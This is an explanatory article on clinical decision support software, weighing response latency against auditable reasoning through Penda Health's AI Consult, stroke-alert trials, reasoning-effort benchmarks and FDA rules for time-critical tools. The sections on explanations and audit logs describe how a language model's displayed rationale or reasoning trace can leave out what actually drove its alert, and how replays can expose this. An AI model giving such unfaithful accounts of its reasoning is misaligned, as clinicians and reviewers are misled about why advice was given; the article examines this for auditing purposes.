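# Latency versus auditable reasoning in clinical decision support systems

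## What clinical decision support is and who needs its reasoning

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. A pop-up about a drug allergy is CDS, and so is a program that reads a chest X-ray before the radiologist does. Much of it runs inside the electronic medical record, where clinicians write notes and order tests and drugs, and its advice is often useful only while the patient is still in the room. If the patient later comes to harm, other people will want to know what the software advised and why, and they may ask years later. Reasoning that people can check takes time to produce and read. Anyone who builds, buys or judges such a system needs to know whether it can answer fast and still keep a record detailed enough to examine properly afterwards.

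### The main kinds of system

The oldest kind is the rule-based alert. Programmers write a message and specify the circumstances in which it appears. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, introduced such a system in 2019 and 2020, with decision trees in the medical record that reminded clinicians what to do for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within twelve months, though other quality work at Penda contributed. The trees covered few conditions, and a large gap in history taking and diagnosis remained.

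A risk score combines several measurements into one number. British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness, so anyone with the chart can recalculate it. A total of seven or more should prompt an emergency assessment.

Nobody can redo an image triage system's calculations by hand. The software learns patterns from large numbers of labelled scans and sorts new ones by whether they look abnormal. *Beyond autonomy* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 99.9% for ChestLink, Oxipit's chest X-ray screening system, meaning it misses about one abnormal film in a thousand. When it misses one, there is no written rule to look up that would explain why.

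Penda's later system, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, to check clinicians' notes. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as diagnosis or medications, the software sends the notes so far to the model. It then shows a green tick if the model finds no problem, a yellow bell if there is something the clinician may want to read, or a red pop-up if the problem looks dangerous. The clinician must acknowledge a red pop-up before going on, but still makes every decision. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of 9,691 patients that also found better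 notes and treatment plans with the tool. The rate of treatment failure within 14 days did not differ significantly (2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without; adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The newest kind is the agent, in which a language model chooses a step, carries it out through other software, reads the result and chooses again. Microsoft's MAI-DxO works this way on simulated patients. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced its test, in which a second language model holds the case file and releases findings only on request, so the agent has to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. Commercial products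 for live care can have less autonomy. Oracle Health's agent listens to the appointment and drafts orders for laboratory tests, imaging and drugs for a physician to review and approve, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*.

### How a language model writes its answer

The problem of reasoning is most acute with advisers and agents, because they can produce fluent reasons for almost anything, so it helps to know how they generate those reasons.

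A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. From all the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again. The probabilities depend on a setting called temperature. At temperature *T*, a token *i* with score *z<sub>i</sub>* has a probability of exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) divided by the sum of that expression over all tokens. With just two candidates, scoring 2.0 and 1.5, the probabilities are 62% and 38% at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the temperature AI Consult used during the trial, they are 99.3% and 0.7%. A low temperature therefore makes the output nearly, but not perfectly, repeatable.

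Each token requires another run of the calculation, so longer output takes more time. A model that writes 100 tokens a second needs half a second for a 50-token warning, and twenty seconds more if it first writes a 2,000-token reasoning trace, which is the text a language model writes while working towards its answer. Developers train reasoning models to write a trace, and it tends to help on hard questions because each token of the trace becomes an input to everything after it.

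Korom and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models do better on difficult health questions, but Penda chose GPT-4o instead, partly for its speed, because it found that clinicians needed feedback soon enough to act on it. After engineers reworked the code, replies took under three seconds on average.

AI Consult instructs its model to return a colour, a rationale for the colour and an action to consider. If the model writes them in that order, the written rationale cannot have influenced the colour, though it may still be correct. A reasoning trace written before the answer can influence it, but may omit the factors that actually determined the answer. Some suppliers also withhold the trace, and some models do part of their intermediate work in numbers, without producing text.

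### One alert and the terms for examining it

Suppose a clinician prescribes amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, to a four-year-old whose record lists a penicillin allergy. Three seconds after the clinician leaves the medication field, a red pop-up warns that a penicillin allergy is on file and suggests considering a different antibiotic.

Those three seconds are the latency, the time from the request or triggering event to advice on the clinician's screen. The sentence in the pop-up is the explanation, meaning whatever the software shows a person as the grounds for its advice, whether or not those grounds produced the advice. Suppose the model also wrote a short trace while producing the alert, and the trace mentions only the allergy. A trace is faithful if it reports the factors that determined the output, so this one is faithful only if the allergy is what turned the alert red.

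The hospital can check this if it kept an audit log, a time-stamped record of inputs, software versions, outputs and user actions. In this case the log would hold the note as it stood at 14:02:10, the model release and its instructions, the text of the pop-up, and the clinician's click two seconds later. With those in hand the hospital can run a replay: the same system version on the recorded input, first unchanged and then with the allergy deleted. If the alert disappears, the allergy mattered. If it stays red, something else in the note was enough to trigger it, perhaps a dose ten times too high, and the explanation left that out. A clinician who trusted the explanation might have switched antibiotics and carried the dosing mistake over to the new drug. (One run of each version settles little, since the model picks tokens partly by chance.)

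### Three readers

A clinician at the bedside has seconds and mostly wants to know what to do. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians asked how to use and act on an output within their existing routine, while the experts were more inclined to offer technical characteristics and performance figures. Sixteen people is a small sample, but Penda's experience suggests the same. The first version of AI Consult's interface displayed nothing when the model had no concerns, so clinicians sat waiting in case an alert was coming. The green tick, which contains no reasoning, fixed that. One clinician, Njeri, told WNYC, in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, that without the tool she would have sent a sick child home. Instead, she referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis.

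A hospital reviewer examines a case days later, with more time, and needs to see it as it stood when the clinician saw it. When Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases from the first version of AI Consult, each file held the notes from before the advice, the advice, and the notes from after it. On a scale where 1 meant actively harmful and 5 outstanding, the team gave 64 fives, 21 fours and 14 threes; one visit had too little documentation to judge. Agweyu and colleagues had a panel of family physicians review 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians had followed the advice fully in 195 of these encounters, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel judged the clinicians' choice unjustified in 716.

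Reviewers can make all of those judgements without a reasoning trace, because inputs, outputs and later notes are enough to find bad advice. But to prevent another bad alert, somebody has to know why the model produced the 42 it did, and a reviewer can establish that only with a reliable trace or the means to run a replay.

A regulator or a court may review a case years later, when the clinician has forgotten it and the supplier may have replaced the model several times. Outsiders also have no particular reason to trust the hospital or the supplier, so they need proof of which version ran and what the screen displayed, and proof that nobody has edited the log since. Agweyu and colleagues publish much of what a replay would need: the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, the temperature, a limit of 1,024 output tokens, and the full text of a version-controlled prompt. Penda and its software vendor also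 offer a working demonstration copy, for $700 plus up to $500 a month, for up to three years from publication. But OpenAI owns the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), and an outsider can repeat the run only while OpenAI keeps that release available.

"Explainable" and "auditable" are therefore different properties. An explainable system gives its user reasons she can use now, while an auditable one lets somebody else later reconstruct and test what happened. In what Penda called shadow mode, AI Consult ran as usual for clinicians in the comparison group and logged every response, but displayed nothing. Reviewers could audit those responses even though the clinicians saw no explanation. Conversely, when a doctor pastes a case into a public chatbot, reads a clear explanation and closes the tab, the hospital has no record to audit.

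This is also why speed and examination don't always have to conflict. The clinician doesn't have to read the log, so the screen can show one line while the log keeps a very long record. But the log can only include reasoning that the model wrote out, so it will have none if the hospital chose a model that skips this step because it is slow.

### When the software acts without approval

So far, a clinician has stood between the software and the patient. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose a five-level scale for what happens as the clinician's role shrinks. They assign a level to each combination of task, action and workflow, so one product can have several levels at once.

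| Level | Name | A use that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Software displays a guideline or a chart of past results |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | AI Consult warns about a prescription |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Oracle's agent drafts a laboratory order and a physician approves it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Software changes a blood-pressure dose within set limits, and nobody approves each change |
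| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Software runs a patient's treatment over months and revises its own plan |

Liu and Liu mark two boundaries on this scale. At A2, the software begins to prepare actions that a computer could execute, and a person must give explicit, informed approval in each case before release. At A3, that approval is no longer required. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also puts its critical transition where advice turns into delegated execution. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that Utah officials drew a similar line in draft legislation in November 2026, separating systems that wait for a clinician's decision from systems that act first.

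Some hospitals expect AI to adjust treatment without human involvement soon. NYU Langone Health has an AI assistant for patients who measure their blood pressure at home, and a human is still involved in every dose change. Devin Mann, who directs digital health innovation there, told MedCity News (2026) that in five years no human will be involved.

Requiring approval gives someone the chance to stop bad advice before it reaches the patient. It also means that person can later explain what she saw and why she agreed. The first benefit is easy to overrate, because the Kenyan panel thought many of the clinicians' responses were unjustified and because of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice too readily or to miss what the system does not flag. At A3, individual decisions have neither benefit. If a dose went up on Tuesday and the patient fainted on Wednesday, the log would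 be the only account of the decision, and a log containing only the new dose would not explain it. A nurse in *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* welcomed the idea of software coordinating the next steps in care, but would still want to know what it had done.

For actions that staff can measure and undo, results seem to matter more than a system's reasoning. Home readings show fairly quickly whether a new dose works, and a hospital that watches the readings could catch a bad system sooner than one that reads its reasoning. This does not hold where the harm is permanent. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026), which discusses AI that moves equipment or patients, proposes limiting what a system may do by how well people can detect, interrupt and reverse its failures, and requiring forensic records in proportion to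 the risk. Neither proposal has been tested empirically yet, and *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* concludes that existing frameworks do not clearly define how human oversight should scale with autonomy.

A system that needs less approval does not always need to answer faster. A blood-pressure adjustment at home can usually wait several minutes while a model writes out its reasoning, whereas AI Consult has to respond before the clinician moves from one field to the next. When nobody is waiting for the answer, a supplier can hardly cite latency as the reason for a missing reasoning trace.

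## How fast the answer has to be

A clinical decision support system has to answer within two time limits, which are easy to confuse. The clinical limit is how long treatment can wait before the delay harms the patient. The interface limit is how long the clinician stays on the screen where advice can still change what she does.

The time available for an answer varies widely. In a large vessel occlusion stroke, a clot blocks one of the brain's main arteries, and doctors remove it through a catheter (thrombectomy). *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives a target of under 90 minutes from the patient's arrival at the hospital to the use of the thrombectomy device. Clinicians usually have an hour or more for suspected sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.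 In an ordinary clinic, the answer has to arrive during the visit. At Penda, clinicians without AI Consult spent a median of 13 minutes on each patient.

The interface clock is much shorter and has little to do with how ill the patient is. The child with the penicillin allergy may not swallow a dose for half an hour, but the warning has to appear before the clinician signs the prescription and turns to the parent. Penda first considered running the check only when a patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. In testing, it found that the clinician had often explained the plan by then and it was awkward to take back, so the advice came too late however quickly the model replied. AI Consult therefore now runs each time the clinician leaves a field.

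### The half-second recommendation

*CDS Hooks* 2.0.1 recommends that decision support services respond "on the order of 500 ms", or about half a second. This is the closest thing to an official figure for response time at the interface. The specification, now in its 2.0.1 version, comes from HL7, a body that writes standards for exchanging health data, and describes how a medical record system can call outside decision support. The record system sends a request at certain points in the clinician's work, called hooks, such as opening a chart or signing an order. The service replies with "cards", which can hold information, a suggestion to accept or reject, or a link to something longer.

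This is a "SHOULD" in the specification's formal vocabulary, so a supplier with a good reason can take longer and still conform. The wording was stricter in 2018, when HL7's text had "must" and a reviewer from the University of Utah asked for "should ideally", arguing that the speed was desirable but not an absolute requirement. FHIR Chat's *docs / Issue #310 May 2018 Ballot Comment 104* (2018) records the request.

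The figure appears in a passage about fetching patient data, a problem the specification addresses with prefetching. A service lists in advance the records it needs, such as the latest blood sugar result, and the record system can send them with the request so that the service doesn't have to ask for each item. The record system may decline, in which case the service has to fetch the data itself or fail.

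Designers of decision support cared about speed well before language models reached the clinic. *Theory of radiologist interaction with instant messaging decision support tools* collects older design rules, including ten "commandments" that begin with "Speed is Everything". Another rule in the collection is that explanations should be available on demand, so the idea of giving a quick answer and showing the reasons on request isn't new either.

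AI Consult takes just under three seconds, about six times as long as HL7 recommends. Penda can accept this delay because the check runs in the background while the clinician keeps typing. A check that froze the screen for three seconds at every order would be much harder to justify.

### Adding up the delay

For a language model, the delay is roughly a sum:

latency = network + record retrieval + input processing + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) ÷ generation speed

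Input processing is the time the model needs to work through the prompt and the patient's notes before it produces its first token. Suppose the network takes 0.1 seconds, record retrieval 0.4 and input processing 0.5, and the model writes an 80-token answer at 80 tokens a second. The clinician sees the advice after two seconds. If the model first writes 2,000 reasoning tokens, they add 25 seconds, for a total of 27. At the same speed, HL7's half-second would allow 40 tokens even if everything else took no time, which is enough for a short warning but not for any reasoning worth keeping.

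Measurements fit the sum quite well. In *MedPsy*, Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026) ran two small models on the same laptop with 30 medical exam questions. Their own model, MedPsy-4B, generated 738 tokens per answer at 83.9 tokens a second, which predicts 8.8 seconds; the measured median was 8.75. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the general model they built it from, generated 2,727 tokens at nearly the same speed, which predicts 33.2 seconds; the measured time was 34.6. Almost all of the difference in time came from the number of tokens each model generated.

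On weak hardware, the other terms can account for most of the delay. A still smaller version of MedPsy began answering a prompt of about 500 tokens after 0.06 seconds on the laptop but after 12.9 seconds on a phone. When the phone processed 4,134 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words of notes, the first token took 94 seconds and the whole reply took 95. Cutting the reasoning would have saved almost no time. Sending fewer notes would have shortened the wait a great deal, but with the risk of leaving out an important one.

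*MedVerse* (2026) describes a system that plans a medical answer as a set of branches and writes the independent ones at the same time, so the wait depends on the longest chain of steps rather than the total number of tokens. This could produce a longer record for audit with the same delay, although planning took 39% of the running time.

The time needed to read a model's reasoning is often a tighter limit than the time needed to generate it. A trace of 2,000 tokens is about 1,500 words, which takes six and a quarter minutes to read at 240 words a minute. That is nearly half of a 13-minute visit and fifteen times the 25 seconds the model took to write it. Faster chips will shorten only the writing time. This estimate also leaves out how well clinicians read such text under pressure. A decision is time-critical if it has to be made before the clinician could examine the grounds for the advice.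 The US Food and Drug Administration also considers whether a decision is time-critical when it decides which software to regulate as a medical device.

### What deployed systems saved

The best evidence on how quickly clinicians need an answer comes from stroke care. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* reports a trial of software that looks for a blocked artery on a brain scan and alerts the stroke team. The trial was cluster randomised, meaning it assigned groups rather than individual patients, and included 243 patients who had a thrombectomy over one year. Treatment began 11 minutes sooner with the software.

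Before-and-after studies have found similar results but are weaker evidence. Akhter and colleagues compared 84 patients treated before their hospital adopted Viz.ai's software with 138 treated afterwards, and reported a shorter time from arrival to the start of the procedure in the later group. One of the researchers works for Viz.ai, and the data cover July 2018 to July 2022, when much besides software changed in hospitals. The review *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* describes another before-and-after study, of 262 patients, in which the time from arrival to puncture fell by 15 minutes and transfers from outlying hospitals were 37 minutes faster.

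Most of the 11 minutes saved probably came from helping staff act sooner. They have to notice that one patient among many may have a blocked artery, then gather a team scattered around the building or across town, and an alert on everyone's phone speeds up both. If a stroke system spent an extra 25 seconds writing out its reasoning, it would lose less than 4% of the time saved. Its supplier would struggle to argue that clinical urgency leaves no time for a reasoning trace.

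Penda's experience is different because its tool, AI Consult, works during the visit. The tool was fast enough before launch, but its replies became much slower when many clinicians used it at once. Penda's staff discovered this only by shadowing clinicians. They also measured the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. At first it was 35–40%, whether or not clinicians could see the warnings. After engineers fixed the speed and reliability and managers began coaching clinicians, it fell to 20% among those with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without. Because Penda made these changes close together, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from speed.

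Visits with AI Consult were longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0 without it. The tool produced about seven or eight responses per visit, so even if clinicians had waited three seconds for each one, waiting would account for less than half a minute of the extra 3.4. The two groups took about the same time in visits with few checks, and the gap grew with the number of checks, which suggests that clinicians spent the extra time dealing with the advice. Clinicians with AI Consult also made fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it whose visits were equally long.

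Late or invisible advice also makes the record less useful for audit. During the first month of the rollout, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another look at the child's breathing. The alerts did not yet display reliably, and the software did not yet track whether clinicians acknowledged them. Korom and colleagues could therefore establish what the model had advised, but not whether anyone saw it.

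### What extra thinking time buys

Letting a model reason often improves its advice a lot, but letting it reason for longer usually adds little. A hospital might accept the wait for a longer trace if it made the advice much better.

Several suppliers offer an "effort" setting that controls how much reasoning a model writes. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 fifty hard radiology images at three settings. It took more than six times as long at high effort as at low, and its score rose by one percentage point. Board-certified radiologists scored 83% on the same images. Newer models are much stronger than GPT-5, so its score is weak evidence of what AI can do now, but more reasoning may not help much when a model can't make out the finding in an image.

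Slower models are sometimes more accurate. *Benchmarking large-language-model vision capabilities in oral and maxillofacial anatomy* compared quick and slow models at naming structures in anatomical images. The slower OpenAI and Google models were clearly more accurate, while Microsoft's slower mode was not. OpenAI's slower model took half a minute longer per label, and Google's took about a second longer. These pairs are different models, though, so the reasoning may not explain all of the improvement. The same caution applies to *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models*, which timed 14 models as they chose a specialist for patients with rare diseases.

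| Task and source | Quicker option | Slower option |
|---|---|---|
| Hard radiology images, GPT-5 (Datta and colleagues) | 25% correct in 10.5 s | 26% correct in 65.6 s |
| Anatomy labels, OpenAI (*Benchmarking large-language-model vision capabilities in oral and maxillofacial anatomy*) | GPT-4o, 1.2 s | o3, 33.0 s, 12.7 points more accurate |
| Anatomy labels, Google (same study) | Gemini Flash, 0.5 s | Gemini Pro, 1.4 s, 9.6 points more accurate |
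| Rare-disease triage (*Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models*) | GPT-5.1, 69.5% in 3.4 s | Claude Opus 4.5, 71.4% in 10.8 s |
| Medical exam questions, MedPsy-4B (Vitabile and colleagues; seconds calculated from its laptop speed) | 68.1% with at most 3.6 s of reasoning | 70.3% with at most 17.9 s |

The slowest model in the triage study took 162 seconds per case and was not the most accurate. The least accurate, at 43.8%, was the "thinking" version of a Qwen model whose ordinary version scored 69.3%. Buyers therefore can't assume that a model sold for its reasoning will be more accurate.

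Studies without timings show a similar curve. Antaki, Mikhail and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 models on 260 exam questions in *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering*. They dropped the "minimal" effort setting after it did worst in a small pilot. GPT-5 scored 95.0%, 95.4% and 96.5% at low, medium and high effort, a range of about four questions. The smallest model in the family gained more from effort, rising from 77.3% to 83.1%.

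Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, tested models on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, two of them medical. Turning reasoning on added 12.74 points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the reasoning limit from 1,024 tokens to 8,192 added a further 0.48 to 2.10 points. The models used only a fraction of the larger limit, writing 342 to 788 more tokens per question, which takes four to ten seconds at 80 tokens a second. A gain that small would make no difference in many clinical tasks. Recent models also show diminishing gains from more reasoning outside medicine. On one set of tasks in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol scored 82.4% with no reasoning, 91.0% at low effort and 93.1% at the highest effort.

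The curve may flatten because models lack medical knowledge, which more reasoning cannot supply. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain their models' failures this way in *m1*, where they trained small medical models and varied how long they could reason. Accuracy rose up to about 4,000 tokens and could then fall. When the researchers made a model continue after it had finished, it sometimes changed a correct answer to a wrong one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found a similar pattern on general factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy. For a hospital, this suggests that one second spent fetching the patient's kidney function may help more than ten more seconds of reasoning without it.

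Exam questions probably make the curve look flatter than it would be in live care, because the question writer has already picked out the relevant facts. A real chart is messier, and a model may need time to notice that something is missing. AgentClinic, a test in which a model questions a simulated patient, is closer to live care. In a pilot study, *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) found that two Qwen3 models did best on it with an average of about 400 reasoning tokens per turn, or roughly four seconds. That is still short, but the experiments were small and the patients were simulated.

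Even where extra reasoning adds no accuracy, a hospital may want it for the record. Capping the reasoning to save time can leave that record incomplete. When Vitabile and colleagues limited MedPsy-4B to 300 reasoning tokens, it kept 96.6% of its unrestricted score, but 68% of its traces hit the limit, at which point the software instructed the model to stop thinking and answer. A reviewer would find most of those traces broken off partway. At 900 tokens, fewer than 10% hit the limit. The Qwen3 model also wrote longer final answers under tight limits, so some of its reasoning may have moved from the trace to the answer.

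### Setting a time budget

A hospital can set the budget separately for each task, starting from the action that the advice is meant to change.

1. Find the last moment at which the clinician can still change course easily, and measure from the audit log how long clinicians take to get there. Use the faster clinicians' times, because a system tuned to the median arrives too late for half of them.
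2. Subtract the time needed to read the warning.
3. Subtract network, record retrieval and input processing, measured at the busiest hour of the week.
4. Multiply the remaining seconds by the generation speed and subtract the length of the answer. The result is the most reasoning the model can write.
5. Run past cases from the same hospital at several lengths up to that maximum, and choose the shortest one that longer traces don't clearly beat.

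In the amoxicillin example, suppose the faster clinicians take 12 seconds from choosing the drug to signing the order. A 20-word warning takes five seconds to read at 240 words a minute, and the fixed delays take two at busy times. That leaves five seconds, enough to generate 400 tokens at 80 tokens a second. A 60-token answer leaves 340 for reasoning. That may be enough for a model trained to reason briefly, but a model that normally writes 2,000 would have to stop before finishing its reasoning.

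If the model can't finish in the time allowed, the advice can arrive in stages. Checking for a recorded allergy needs only a lookup, so a simple rule can show that warning within half a second while the language model keeps checking the dose. The model can also start early. CDS Hooks has separate hooks for selecting an order and signing it, so a check that starts when the clinician selects the order can use the seconds before they sign. *Don't Wait to Reply* goes further and proposes that a model reason before the user's next message arrives. The situation may change after the model starts, so the software has to discard any work that no longer applies.

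The card can show the answer first and link to the reasons, for clinicians who want them and reviewers who will need them later. The log should record whether the model wrote the reasons before or after its answer, because only reasons written first can have influenced the advice. A hospital can also have a slower model work through the case independently and correct the quick answer. A correction is useful only while the clinician can still act on it, and frequent reversals cause problems of their own. One Penda clinician complained that the tool "keeps on changing the approach of management".

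Some checks will still run out of time. The screen should then show that the check did not finish, since Penda's clinicians took an empty screen to mean an alert might be on its way. The log should record this too, or a reviewer could later mistake an unfinished check for one that found no problem with the prescription.

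## What US rules ask of fast tools

In the United States, whether decision support software counts as a medical device can depend on how much time a clinician has to think. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has for many years regulated some of this software as medical devices. In December 2016 Congress exempted part of that software through the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software for urgent decisions generally doesn't qualify for the exemption, however well its recommendations are explained.

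### The four criteria

A piece of software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as a clinical guideline.
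3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The ban on images and signals decides many cases regardless of how much time the doctor has or how well the software explains its output. For example, software that looks for a blocked artery on a brain scan is a device even if the doctor has ample time to check the result. The boundary can be fine. The FDA treats one blood glucose result as medical information, but it treats a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, which the ban also covers.

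The FDA also reads "recommendations" narrowly, to include a list of options but not a single specific answer. Since January 2026, however, the agency has said it will not enforce device requirements against a tool that gives one answer where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the tool meets the other criteria. Under this policy, which the FDA calls enforcement discretion, the tool is still legally a device, and the agency could later decide to enforce the requirements.

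The exemption applies to each software function separately, so a single product can be partly a device. Congress also let the government bring an exempt function back under regulation by issuing a final order finding that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What the clinician has to be able to review

The FDA explains how it interprets the independent-review criterion in guidance dated 29 January 2026, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It recommends that the software or its labelling (the documents supplied with it) tell the clinician:

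- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients;
- which inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good they have to be;
- how the developer built and validated it, in plain language, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies.

With each recommendation, the software should also show relevant patient information and flag any missing, corrupted or unexpected input.

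This adds very little latency. A supplier can write the three items in the list once, before the software is used for any patient. The software has to assemble only the facts about the patient on the spot, and much of that is lookup. In the amoxicillin example, a line such as "penicillin allergy on file; weight not recorded" would take a fraction of a second to generate. The FDA's list doesn't include a full reasoning trace, which takes much longer.

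Reading time is the harder constraint, and the FDA recognizes the problem. The agency wants suppliers to avoid information overload by putting the most useful details first and making the rest available as appropriate. A short card with a link to the evidence would fit that advice well.

Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a regulatory consultancy's transcript of the guidance, gives the FDA's example of a program that reads a patient's record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The decision is not urgent, and the labelling explains the program's purpose and users. The FDA would still regulate the program as a device, because the clinician cannot tell which parts of the record it used, whether the training and validation data were independent and representative, or which key variables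 influenced the recommendation.

Some of these requirements may be hard for language models to meet. In another example, a program ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It fails because the clinician cannot get the full study reports or find out which studies best matched her patient. A language model answering from its training has no comparable list of studies. A system that first retrieves a guideline and then shows the passage it used should meet the requirements more easily, since the clinician can read the passage herself.

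The FDA has given developers of such systems little further help. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) presented the agency's position at a public briefing in March. Deoras said that software using a large language model may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables the clinician to review the basis for its recommendations. He also said the FDA has no specific recommendations on what usability testing would demonstrate this, although it may ask for test results when in doubt. The guidance mentions AI only as one of the general methods a developer might describe, so the law firm Covington is nearly right to call it silent on AI.

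### When there is no time to review

The FDA says software intended for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not meet the independent-review criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the advice. It also argues that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user cannot adequately consider other information. The guidance supports this claim about automation bias with a single paper from a 2004 aeronautics conference, which is weak evidence for a rule about hospitals. Researchers have since studied automation bias more directly in experiments with clinicians.

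The FDA illustrates the rule with two nearly identical programs. The first estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. It gives one estimate instead of several options, so it doesn't fit the FDA's interpretation of "recommendations". But a single estimate is clinically appropriate, and the clinician has time to consider its basis, so the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements.

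The other program has the same functionality but predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA regards it as a device and intends to oversee it. Both programs can use the same inputs and show the same explanation, but the clinician has less time to use the explanation from this one. Deoras said there is not sufficient time to consider the basis of the recommendation.

More of the FDA's examples show where it draws the line:

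| What the software does | Does the FDA treat the decision as time-critical? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warns of a drug allergy | No | Exempt, if the clinician can review the basis |
| Chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain | No | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Chooses a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury | Yes | Regulated as a device |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | No | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
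| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care | Yes | Regulated as a device |
| Sounds an alarm for possible stroke or sepsis | Yes | Regulated as a device |
| Predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily measurements | Yes | Regulated as a device |

Making software faster or slower doesn't change whether US rules regulate it as a device. A penicillin warning may have to appear within half a second, before the clinician signs the order, but she can then stop and look up the allergy. A sepsis alarm that took a full minute to compute would still be for a time-critical decision.

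A tool that counts as a device can still be sold, but its supplier has to meet device requirements, which can include clearance or approval by the FDA before sale. This is reasonable, because if the clinician has no time to check the advice, somebody else should check the software beforehand. But a supplier of software for urgent decisions can't qualify for the exemption by writing a better explanation, so the exemption encourages explanation mainly where clinicians have time to read it.

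General-purpose advisers are hard to classify because the same model can produce both routine advice and urgent alarms. AI Consult is an example, although it operates in Kenya, where the FDA has no authority. Its yellow bell suggesting a different long-term blood-pressure drug looks like ordinary advice, but a red alert about a baby's low oxygen looks much more like the FDA's stroke and sepsis alarm. The supplier can't know in advance which kind the next patient will need. An American version would probably have to treat at least its urgent alerts as a device function or leave them out, and leaving them out would make the tool less safe.

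### Objections to the time-critical test

The FDA has never defined "time-critical", and Covington criticises it for leaving the question open since its 2022 guidance. The agency's later answers ruled out some simple tests without offering a better one. Deoras said that a tool warning of harm within 24 hours doesn't necessarily fail, and that neither acute care nor an intensive care patient automatically makes software a device. The heart failure example adds to the uncertainty because the FDA counts the decision as time-critical even though the example uses daily measurements and the FDA gives no time horizon for the prediction.

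A developer can still measure how long clinicians usually have before they must act and how long they need to read the basis for the advice. It can also plant errors in test cases and see whether clinicians catch them in the time available. The FDA hasn't promised to accept such a test, but one would address the agency's stated concern more directly than an argument about whether 24 hours is a long time.

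Another objection is that Congress never mentioned urgency. *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* (McCarty, 2022) reports that the regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson attacked the FDA for adding "time-critical decision making" in 2022. The FDA had then attached the limit to the criterion on recommendations. Its guidance of 6 January 2026 moved the limit to independent review, but the National Law Review noted that some of the old wording remained. The FDA removed that wording in the version of 29 January, in what its note, reproduced by Innolitics, calls a minor correction. Covington concludes that the overall approach to urgent software hasn't changed.

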